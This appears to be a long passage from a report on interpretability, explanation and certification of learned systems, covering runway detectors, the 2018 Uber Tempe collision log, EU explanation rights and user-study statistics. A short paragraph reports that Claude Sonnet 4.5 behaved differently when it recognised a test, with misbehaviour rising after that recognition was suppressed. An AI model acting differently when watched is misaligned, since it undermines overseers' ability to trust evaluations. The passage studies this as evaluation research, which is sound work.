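A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Suppose an authority thinks there is a 10% chance that a detector has a serious hidden fault. The applicant then searches with a method that finds 58% of such faults, like the best tool in *AuditBench*, and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance of a hidden fault is still about 4.5%:

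(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) ≈ 0.045

Halving the doubt is useful, but it is far from enough to replace three billion hours of flight. This estimate is also generous, because that tool worked on language models without looking inside them, and nobody knows whether a method for runway detectors would do as well. To convert an explanation into a failure rate, an applicant would need to know how often the method missed the faults that matter.

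Current interpretability evidence therefore cannot fill the gap. It can support a narrower claim, such as that a detector will work at untested airports because it relies on markings that every runway in the ODD has. The rest of the assurance has to come from monitors, different kinds of sensor, limits on where the system operates, and a crew that can abandon the landing. EASA's initial refusal to accept machine learning at the two highest software levels is consistent with this.

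### Hidden tests or deep understanding

Decker and colleagues found the same disagreement in their interviews with people in industry. Some interviewees wanted authorities to test a system on datasets that only the authorities held. They thought a certifier needed to know only about the model's functions, performance and statistics. Others expected authorities to demand that developers understand their models in depth. Interviewees also disagreed about whether the authority or the developer should use the explanation methods. One reason given for explanations was that a safety argument usually relies on causes, while a network learns correlations.

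Decker and colleagues do not report how many of their 36 interviewees took each side, and only two were certification engineers. The interviews show that practitioners disagree, but not which view is more common among certifiers.

The advantage of hidden data is that an applicant cannot tune its network to pass a test it has never seen. But 3,000 hidden images without a failure support only a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 images, and if the images come from the same airports as the training data, they may contain the same misleading signals. An authority could combine the two approaches by requiring the applicant to predict, from its understanding of the network, which hidden images the detector will get wrong. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that the explanation was faithful as well as persuasive.

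Developers of general-purpose language models have begun to use interpretability for a similar purpose. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in September 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not have carried over to ordinary use. More tests of the same kind could not have settled whether it would. Researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often. Anthropic assessed this evidence itself and did not need any authority to accept it.

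### Why investigators need a record first

After a serious failure, investigators have to find the cause, and someone has to find a fix. Delseny and colleagues add that an explanation should identify the other circumstances in which the failure could happen. This is difficult with a learned system because the training process, not a designer, determined which circumstances cause the failure. They listed the investigation of such systems as an open challenge.

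If a runway detector's recorder stores only the sentence "runway not found because of glare", anyone can read it, but investigators cannot recover the detector's inputs and outputs from it, so they cannot check whether it is true. If the recorder instead stores the images, the detector's outputs and the exact version of the network, specialists can remove the glare from the images and see whether the detector finds the runway. They can also use these records to write an account that anyone can read.

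This is a reason to keep the raw data alongside the logged reasons at level 4 of IEEE 7001. Under EASA's recording objective, EXP-09, the applicant decides what an explanation would require.

Keeping enough data for a faithful rerun takes a lot of storage. Eight cameras that each take 30 two-megapixel pictures a second, at three bytes per pixel, produce about 1.4 gigabytes a second, or more than 5 terabytes an hour. Keeping only the last 30 seconds reduces this to about 43 gigabytes. Compression would reduce it further, but a network might produce a different output from a compressed image than from the original.

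### The Tempe collision, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not on a crosswalk. An automated driving system controlled the vehicle, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the system's recorded data:

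| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the pedestrian | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
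| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way; the system detects an emergency but holds back its response |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the system begins a plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | The operator takes the steering wheel |

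Lidar measures distance with laser light. "Other" meant an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary.

The log and the design together explain much of the failure. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions and recalculated its path from scratch, so it repeatedly treated a person walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history. When a label lasted long enough for the system to estimate movement, it predicted that an object labelled as a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the lane, not across it.

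Better path prediction would have left time to stop. At 44 mph, the car needed a little over 40 metres to stop within the system's braking limits, and 3.9 seconds before impact it was about 74 metres from the point of collision. By 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required harder braking than those limits allowed. The system then waited one second, as Uber had designed it to, in case the emergency was a false alarm. It did not alert the operator when this wait began. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard when braking could reduce the force of a collision but not prevent it.

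The plan recorded in the log shows that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next junction when its speed fell by more than 4 mph between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before impact. From its speed alone, investigators might have concluded that it was braking for the pedestrian.

### What remained unexplained

The log does not show why the labels kept changing. In one passage, the NTSB attributes both the wrong labels and the wrong predicted path to the woman crossing away from a crosswalk and a design that did not consider jaywalkers. Elsewhere, NTSB investigators say that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road. This explains the wrong path much better than the wrong labels. The published account does not establish why the system classified the same person as a vehicle, an unknown object and then a bicycle.

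Investigators with the sensor data and the original software could have tested possible causes. For example, they could have removed the bicycle from the data, or changed the woman's angle to the car, and checked whether the label became stable. Uber instead simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to Uber, this version would have identified the pedestrian about 88 metres away and begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation is evidence about the repair, but it does not show why the earlier version failed, and it came from the company whose system was under investigation.

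Investigators could independently check only part of the record. Volvo's own modules had stored the vehicle's movements, which agreed with Uber's data, but the labels and predicted paths came from Uber alone. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists three members of the group that examined the automation, an NTSB investigator, Uber's chief of staff for automated driving and a technical adviser from Volvo. Investigators often need a manufacturer's help to understand its product, which is a good reason to protect the record from alteration before anyone interprets it.

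A full explanation of the labels might not have changed the main finding. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road, while her phone distracted her, as the probable cause. Video showed her looking down from about six seconds until one second before impact. Investigators concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks and supervision of operators, and criticised its decision to switch off Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it. The evidence for these findings came from cameras, company records and interviews, not from inside a network. An explanation of the labels would have been more useful for finding other places where the same software might fail.

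### Recorders for automated vehicles

The new UN rules require automated vehicles to store data that UN News (2026) describes only as safety-relevant. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft global regulation also protects the data against unauthorised access and manipulation, and regulates their format and accessibility. These protections would have helped investigators in Tempe, who relied on Uber for the most important part of the record.

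Manufacturers must also report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An authority could learn from these reports that a system keeps mislabelling people with bicycles, even if no single incident leads to a full investigation.

An event data recorder stores a vehicle's movements around the time of a crash, while a data storage system for automated driving records what the automation was doing. GlobalAutoRegs lists the existing UN rules as Regulation No. 160 for event data recorders, No. 169 for those in heavy vehicles, and No. 157 for automated driving. Regulators plan further work on event data recorders for March 2027 and November 2028.

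Automotive suppliers want limits on the data they must keep. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from their European association, CLEPA, warns that mandatory storage of non-essential data would needlessly increase cloud storage costs. That is a reasonable objection to keeping every camera image from every journey, but a much weaker one to keeping the last half-minute before a crash, together with the labels, predicted paths and software version.

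A recorder can comply with Regulation No. 157 by logging only time-stamped events, such as the system being switched on or off, a request for the driver to take over, or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. In the Tempe crash, such a log would have recorded that the automation was on until just before the impact, but not that it had repeatedly relabelled the pedestrian.

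## What affected people need

A patient, passenger or pedestrian, unlike an investigator, may encounter a learned system only once, without knowing it, and can't look inside it. They might need an explanation when deciding whether to accept the system, trying to stay safe around it, or disputing what it did.

### Before, during and after

Before treatment, patients need information that helps them decide whether to consent. If a program will read their chest X-ray, they may want to know how often it misses a collapsed lung in people like them, and whether a radiologist will also look at the image. The public summaries of medical devices cover some of this. Pedestrians are not asked for consent. Airline passengers consent only loosely, by buying a ticket, and rely on the authority that approved the aircraft.

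During use, people need to predict what the system will do. A pedestrian at the kerb wants to know whether the approaching car will stop, and the car can show this by slowing down early. A patient whose symptoms don't fit a negative result can ask for a second look if they know diagnostic programs miss some cases. A passenger can do little except follow the crew's instructions.

People affected by a learned system may want to contest a decision to get it changed, or seek redress for harm that can't be undone. They need the reasons for a decision to contest it, and they need to know what caused the harm and who is responsible to seek redress. European rights to explanation mainly help people contest decisions.

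### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people access to their data and to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

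Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) held that it contained no such legally binding right. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached the opposite conclusion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and said the rest was a trade secret.

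The Court ruled that Article 15 gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation", because they cannot contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be a concise and intelligible explanation. The company must give this explanation even if the calculation is complex.

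The word "actually" matters to anyone who would answer such a request with an interpretability method, because the explanation must be faithful to the calculation the agency used as well as plainly worded. A clear account of a different calculation fails the Court's test. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong. The agency had sent CK a score showing very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

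The Court of Justice's ruling gives people less help with checking fidelity. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that CK receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores that the agency had calculated in the same way during the six months before and after hers. With these she could have tested whether the agency treated her consistently. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. If a company believes that an answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule of generally refusing access where a trade secret was at stake.

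The GDPR may change. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that a draft law to amend it was still before the European Parliament in August. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes that one draft the member states were discussing no longer included a proposal to weaken Article 22.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second right. Under the current text, as set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision. Several conditions apply:

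- The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and emergency calls.
- The deployer must have taken a decision on the basis of the system's output.
- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.
- No other EU law may already provide the same right.

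Because of the last condition, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Some cases still meet that condition. Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025), in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, argue that Article 86 covers any use of a system that could substantially influence a decision, even when a person makes the decision. But they also cite a 2023 ruling that widened the GDPR's reach by finding that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if another company's choice depends decisively on it.

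Article 86 excludes point 2 of Annex III, which covers safety components of critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists these areas as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

It is less clear when the right takes effect. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, which predates this year's amendments, it starts on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) did not change that date but postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. A refused applicant could argue that the right already exists because Annex III lists credit scoring. A bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The bank's reading seems stronger, and it would mean that Article 86 is in force for 16 months before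 it covers any system.

The Act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Are the rights weakest where people can be injured?

These rights may be weakest for physically dangerous systems, because such systems often control events without making a decision about anyone. The table lists six events that test this. Only the first entry under the GDPR is based on a court judgment, and the others are interpretations of the text.

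| Event | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| A credit score leads to a refused phone contract | Yes | Only where the GDPR gives no right |
| A program ranks emergency calls and an ambulance comes late | Only if the ranking counts as an automated decision | Yes |
| A safety component that controls traffic lights fails | Unlikely | No, because of the infrastructure exception |
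| The X-ray program misses a collapsed lung | Unlikely if a radiologist decides | No, unless Annex III also lists its use |
| A driverless car hits a pedestrian | Unlikely | No |
| The runway detector contributes to a crash | Unlikely | No |

The last four rows support the expectation, but the second does not. Wendehorst and Dorffner confirm that Article 86 covers systems that rank emergency calls or sort emergency patients, even though a late ambulance can kill. These systems determine who gets help first. The right therefore seems to depend on whether a system sorts people, which many of the most dangerous systems don't do.

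The pedestrian's lawyer could argue that failing to brake was an automated decision with a very significant effect on her, and the wording of Article 22 might just allow that. But the article's exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent suggest that its drafters were thinking of banks, employers and public offices. The examples in the GDPR's preamble also fit this reading, since they are an online credit application and online recruitment.

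The infrastructure exception is harder to explain this way. If safety components never made decisions about people, Article 86 would not apply to them and the Act would not need to exclude them. Wendehorst and Dorffner say only that these systems are out of place in Annex III. But a program that chose which district loses power during a shortage could endanger someone who depends on a ventilator at home. If the program counted as a safety component, that person would have no right under Article 86 to ask why their district was chosen.

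Aviation rules are unlikely to fill the gap for passengers. When the EU writes those rules, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter from those requirements. EASA could still propose a right for passengers, but the Act does not require it to.

Even where the right to explanation is weak, liability rules can protect injured people and may let them win a claim without learning why a network misclassified a scene. For international flights, the Montreal Convention makes the airline liable for injuries in an accident up to a fixed limit, even if the airline was not at fault. The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to make the manufacturer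 disclose evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

### What would have changed the result?

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, which state how a person's data would have to differ for the result to change. These explanations don't require an account of the model's internal logic. In their example, a loan applicant who earns £30,000 learns that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

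Suppose a lender calculates a score by taking income and subtracting twice the applicant's existing debts, both in thousands of pounds, and approves loans at 25 or above. An applicant with an income of 30 and debts of 10 scores 10. Many changes would bring the score to 25, so the lender needs a rule for choosing the smallest. Wachter and colleagues suggest this distance between the real data x and the changed data x′:

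d(x, x′) = |x₁ − x₁′|/MAD₁ + |x₂ − x₂′|/MAD₂ + …

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how much an input typically varies between people. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if people differ widely on that input anyway. Say it is 10 for income. The table shows the distances if it is 3 for debts, and if it is 6:

| Change that gives a score of 25 | Distance if MAD for debts is 3 | Distance if MAD for debts is 6 |
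|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 30 to 45 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Debts fall from 10 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Income rises to 37.5 and debts fall to 6.25 | 2.0 | 1.375 |

With the first value, the lender tells the applicant to earn £15,000 more, and with the second, to pay off £7,500. Both statements are true of the model, so the lender can't use fidelity to choose between them. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals, since the person may be unable to make the smallest change.

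For a neural network, a computer searches for the changed data by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the network, y′ is the result the person wanted, and λ is a number that the computer raises until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues tried this on a small network that predicted law students' grades. One version of the distance, which ignored the different scales of the inputs, proposed an earlier grade average of −1.6. A better version told one student that she would have had an average predicted score if her entrance test result had been 33.5 instead of 28, and if she had been white.

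That answer showed that the result depended on race, which would give her grounds to contest it. But a counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't show that the network ignores race. White students assessed by the same network received explanations that mentioned only their test results.

The Court of Justice appears to approve of the idea, as it suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result. Such an explanation is useful to someone who has been refused a loan. If the lender recorded her income as £30,000 and she earns £46,000, she can show the mistake. If the figure is right, she can pay off debts and apply again, though the lender may have changed its model by then.

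A collision is different because the person cannot try again. The Uber vehicle in Tempe might have braked if the woman had used a crosswalk, but saying so would not help her family and would suggest that she was to blame. This difficulty arises because a counterfactual explanation of this kind holds the network fixed and changes the person's data. Redress requires holding the person's behaviour fixed and changing the system, for instance by checking whether the vehicle would have braked in time if its software had kept her earlier positions. Only someone with the software and the recorded data can test that counterfactual.

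### What people understand and want

Public preferences seem to follow a similar division. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members. The jurors heard evidence over five days, then chose between systems that were more accurate and systems that were easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanation at least as much for recruitment and for dealing with offenders. One reason they gave for wanting explanations, which applies far more to job applicants than to stroke patients, was that people could learn from them and improve their prospects.

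The sample of thirty-six people was small, but they had time to think. *Public Attitudes Value Interpretability but Prioritize Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) reports a compatible result from seven studies with 2,475 people. When the stakes were high, participants considered interpretability more important but were also more willing to give it up for accuracy. Both groups of participants had to choose between interpretability and accuracy. Rudin would object that an interpretable model is often just as accurate.

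People can also like an explanation without understanding the system any better. In *How People Reason with Counterfactual and Causal Explanations for AI Decisions in Familiar and Unfamiliar Domains* (2023), Celar and Byrne compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, such as "because you asked for a high amount". People found the counterfactual ones more helpful but were no better at predicting what the AI would decide. They did make more accurate decisions of their own after seeing counterfactuals.

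### Understanding on the public's behalf

Most people will never examine a neural network, so one view is that authorities and courts should understand it for them. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* partly supports this view. The Vienna court needed an expert to work out what CK should receive, and a judge may see trade secrets that CK may not. Public opinion also offers some support. *How Do People Feel About AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, found that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

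The other view is that people need direct access because they know things their representatives don't. CK knew whether she could afford €10 a month. Her case also shows that representation can go badly. The data protection authority took her side, and a court agreed in October 2019. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce that decision, then concluded that the credit agency had already told her enough. The Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025.

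Which side of the disagreement is right depends on who holds the missing facts. In a credit case, the affected person often does, so giving them an explanation can uncover an error that no authority would notice. In a crash, most of these facts are in the recorder and the software, where an investigator can find them more easily. But an injured pedestrian still knows where she was walking and what she saw. She should at least be able to compare this with the official account, and to have her own expert examine the record if the two conflict. The levels that IEEE 7001 sets for the public would not give her this.

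Authorities can also consult the public in advance, as EASA has done. For a 2021 study of air taxis and delivery drones, it surveyed about 3,700 residents of six European urban areas, and 83% had a positive first impression. In a later survey on the ethics of AI, it asked more than 200 aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses. Their average acceptance was about 4.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, and roughly two thirds rejected at least one of the uses.

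Answers like these can help EASA decide what to allow and which worries to address first. They are not informed consent, because nobody told the respondents how often a particular aircraft would fail or in what conditions. The second survey didn't ask passengers. A resident who liked the idea of air taxis in 2021 has not agreed to let one with an untested detector fly over their house, and if it crashed there, the survey wouldn't help them find out why.

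## Judging one method against several audiences

The most direct way to judge an interpretability method is to give its explanations to one audience at a time and see whether people make better decisions with them than without.

### Real tasks, simpler tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three ways to evaluate an explanation. For a saliency map from the pedestrian detector of an automated vehicle, they would work like this:

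- Application-grounded evaluation puts real users to work on their real task, or on part of it. The detector's own engineers would use the maps to look for a fault.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Members of the public could look at a scene and its map, then predict whether the detector will report a pedestrian.
- Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates a proxy for quality, such as the result of a deletion test.

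A deletion test is easy to run, but it is weak evidence that an explanation will help engineers find more faults. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once studies with people have validated the type of model or explanation. They also say the evaluation should match the claim, so an applicant that claims its maps help engineers should test them with engineers.

For tests on a real task, they recommend comparing the method with explanations that people write, which is a demanding baseline. If a colleague's note that "it misses people who aren't on a crosswalk" helps engineers more than fifty maps do, the applicant should probably supply the note.

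### Who acts on the result

Orgad and colleagues call an interpretability result actionable if it informs decisions outside interpretability research. They list audiences with examples of what each might do. Their groups match the five audiences in certification only in part:

| Audience | Closest groups in Orgad and colleagues | Example actions | Output they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | AI developers and researchers; deployment engineers | Curate training data; debug failures | Analysis of individual data points; explanations of errors |
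| Authority | Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance | Summaries of the whole system |
| Operator | Domain experts; end users | Check the reasoning; trust or override an output | Explanations in the terms of the field, or in everyday language |
| Investigator | None | – | – |
| Affected person | None | – | – |

For people who use a model's outputs, Orgad and colleagues would measure whether explanations improve performance on the task. They also want explanations to stay stable when someone repeats the analysis or changes the input slightly. For regulators, they ask whether a method makes audits more feasible and less costly.

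Several recent frameworks turn such needs into a form or a score. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, derive one scoresheet from the needs of many stakeholders. An assessor records whether explanations are interactive, include a confidence level and answer questions such as "why not?" or "what if?". The assessor also rates their reliability as low or high and records the steps that ensure it. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) proposes a card, for both end users and regulators, that describes a method and reports its performance. Both would help an authority compare products, but a completed form does not show that the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

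*XAI-Arena* (2026) scores explanations by audience. A language model takes on different roles, such as line manager or end user, and in each role rates the same explanation for qualities like clarity and adequacy for the task. This method is quick and repeatable, but the ratings are a model's predictions of what people in those roles would think.

### Defining the gain

The measure that certification needs is simpler:

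gain = success rate with the explanation − success rate without it

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, define the behavioural value of an explanation in this way, and note that it can be negative. A success rate alone does not measure the gain. For example, Orgad and colleagues cite a competition in which interpretability tools helped people detect 49% of the backdoors that researchers had hidden in image classifiers, significantly more than with methods that explain a network through examples from a dataset. Calculating the gain would also require the detection rate for people without any tool.

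Guo and colleagues advise first checking how much room for improvement exists. If engineers already find 95% of faults unaided, no explanation can raise their detection rate by more than 0.05. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people judged the sentiment of reviews, and found gains between −0.02 and 0.01. The explanations added little to the information people had already used in their judgements, so researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot study without explanations.

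They also prove that a perfectly rational person who has the model's inputs and output gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them. Explanations can still help real operators, who overlook information they already have. The proof assumes one fixed model, so it doesn't cover an engineer who is deciding whether the network is faulty. The engineer's map depends on the network's weights, which can't be determined from the image, so it may contain new information.

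### An illustration with a pedestrian detector

The following test and its pass marks are invented for illustration. Suppose a team trains several versions of a pedestrian detector, some sound and others with a deliberate fault. The team creates the fault by training mostly on images of people at crosswalks, so the faulty detectors rely partly on the painted stripes and may miss someone who crosses elsewhere.

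| Audience | Decision | Suitable form | Measure | Pass mark for the gain, with any further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | What to repair | Maps for hundreds of detections and misses, with tools to make more | Share who name the planted fault | 0.10; no more false alarms on sound detectors |
| Authority (its software specialist) | Whether to accept that the detector relies on people's shapes | A summary of the maps for each part of the ODD, with the tests behind it | Share of correct verdicts on mock applications, half of them faulty | Above 0; specialists reject at least 90% of the faulty applications |
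| Operator (a safety driver) | Whether to brake or steer now | An outline around each person the detector has found | Share of simulated scenes in which the driver responds correctly and in time | Above 0; no worse when the detector misses someone |
| Investigator | What caused a collision, and where it could recur | Maps recalculated from the recorded images and the exact software | Share who name the cause of a staged collision and predict which new scenes will fail | 0.10 |
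| Affected person (an injured pedestrian) | Whether to dispute the official account | One marked image, with a plain statement of what the detector found and missed | Share who can say what the system did and what they could dispute | Above 0; at least 80% answer correctly |

Each pass mark for the gain applies to the lower end of its 95% interval, so a lucky result in a small study is less likely to pass.

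The safety driver sees outlines around the people the detector has found, because outlines can be read at once and a coloured saliency map over the road would take time. The driver may also notice a person without an outline, which is the case that matters most. If a trial left out pedestrians the detector misses, a display that encouraged drivers to relax could score well.

The engineers' test needs fault-free detectors for a different reason. An engineer who always blamed crosswalk stripes would find every planted fault of this kind without learning anything from the maps. The maps that Adebayo and colleagues tested could also lead an engineer to blame the stripes wrongly.

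The five results should not be averaged. Suppose the gains are 0.30 for engineers, 0.10 for specialists, −0.06 for drivers, 0.15 for investigators and 0.01 for pedestrians. The average is 0.10, which looks acceptable even though the drivers do worse. An authority could accept the maps as a tool for engineers but not allow the display in the vehicle.

### Fourteen engineers out of twenty

Suppose 20 engineers examine a faulty detector with the map and 14 name the fault. Another 20 work without the map and 8 name it. The gain is

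14/20 − 8/20 = 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30

The standard error, which measures how much this result would vary between studies by chance, is

√(0.70 × 0.30/20 + 0.40 × 0.60/20) = √0.0225 = 0.15

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.006 to 0.594, so the map might help very little or a great deal. If only 13 engineers had found the fault with the map, the interval would have included zero. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small groups, gives an interval that includes zero even for the original result, from about −0.006 to 0.538.

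The engineers' pass mark requires the lower end of the interval to reach 0.10, so this result fails. More participants would help if the success rates stayed the same:

| Engineers in each group | Approximate 95% interval for a gain of 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.006 to 0.594 |
| 44 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| 77 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| 173 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

If the true rates are 0.70 and 0.40, a study with 20 engineers in each group has only about an even chance of producing an interval for the difference that lies above zero. With about 40 in each group, the chance rises to 80%. To have the same chance of detecting a smaller improvement, from 0.40 to 0.50, a team would need about 385 engineers in each group, which is more than many manufacturers could find.

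The study would need fewer engineers if each one examined several detectors, some with maps and some without, because this removes much of the effect of differences in skill. But ten answers from one person provide less information than ten answers from different people, so the calculation has to allow for this. The detectors should also have different faults. If they all relied on crosswalk stripes, the study would show only that the map helps people notice that fault.

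### Why fidelity must be a floor

A false explanation can do well in a user test if it is persuasive. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI. Saliency maps, which highlighted the words that influenced the AI, raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with no explanation. Maps that highlighted random words raised it by 0.07. The intervals for the two gains overlap, so the real maps may not have been better than the random ones. A test of saliency maps should include a third group that receives random maps, as a drug trial includes a placebo group.

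Misleading explanations can also affect experts. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a study with 41 domain experts and a model that used race and gender. Those who learned this did not trust the model, but explanations that omitted race and gender led others to trust it.

Guo and colleagues consider faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for an explanation to improve human understanding. The random maps suggest this may be right for a single experiment, but certification has to cover untested scenes. If a map helps only because its errors happen to match good advice in the test scenes, the gain may disappear in new conditions, such as rain.

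An explanation method should therefore have to meet a minimum level of fidelity, whatever its other benefits. Before any trial with people, the applicant would show that the map changes when the network's weights are randomised, and that deleting the highlighted areas lowers the score more than deleting random areas of the same size. The applicant would repeat the deletion test in each part of the ODD. Fidelity above the minimum would count only if it improved someone's decisions.

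The applicant should also measure fidelity separately for pedestrians. *FFAM* (2024), which tests saliency maps for three-dimensional object detectors, reports results by type of object. One method, GradCAM, had a deletion score of 0.239 for pedestrians and 0.380 for vehicles, where lower is better. On an insertion test, which adds the highlighted parts back, it scored 0.777 for pedestrians and 0.833 for vehicles, where higher is better. Because GradCAM did better on pedestrians in the deletion test but better on vehicles in the insertion test, a single fidelity score for the whole detector could hide a weakness.

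In the same paper, maps for several detectors concentrated on pedestrians' heads and shoulders. Even maps this plausible have to pass the deletion test.

### When audiences need incompatible things

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the rigorous documents needed to demonstrate compliance may conflict with the simplicity that end users want. No single display will satisfy both needs, but a method can produce both the engineer's maps and the pedestrian's marked image from the same calculation.

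Conflicting interests are harder to resolve with a better format. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, where everyone wants to improve the system, from adversarial ones, where the provider would lose something if the explanation revealed a problem. Engineers debugging their own detector are in a cooperative setting, while an injured pedestrian and the manufacturer are usually in an adversarial one. Even a faithful map that suits the pedestrian needs an independent check if the manufacturer chose which image to show.

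### The cost of asking people

User studies are rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found that only 128, or 0.7%, included some form of human study. Cost is probably one reason. Another is that each result applies to only one task. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with real tasks in the rows, methods in the columns and measured performance in each cell, and acknowledge that filling it would be expensive. If the applicant tested three methods with five audiences in four kinds of weather, the table would have 60 cells, and testing 80 people in each would require 4,800 results.

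The applicant does not need to fill the whole table. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks may have similar explanation needs if they share features such as the time available and the user's expertise. If engineers do similar work with two detectors, evidence from the first could then support a smaller study of the second. This is a hypothesis, so the applicant would still have to show that the two tasks have similar explanation needs.

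Simulations can also rule out a poor design before anyone recruits participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a software agent on the information that people would receive and measures how well it performs the task. One simulation tested saliency maps for finding wrong labels in a set of dog photographs. Agents that received the maps were right only 50% to 65% of the time, although the model's prediction alone was enough to reveal the error. A team that ran this simulation first might choose another method for its expensive trial.

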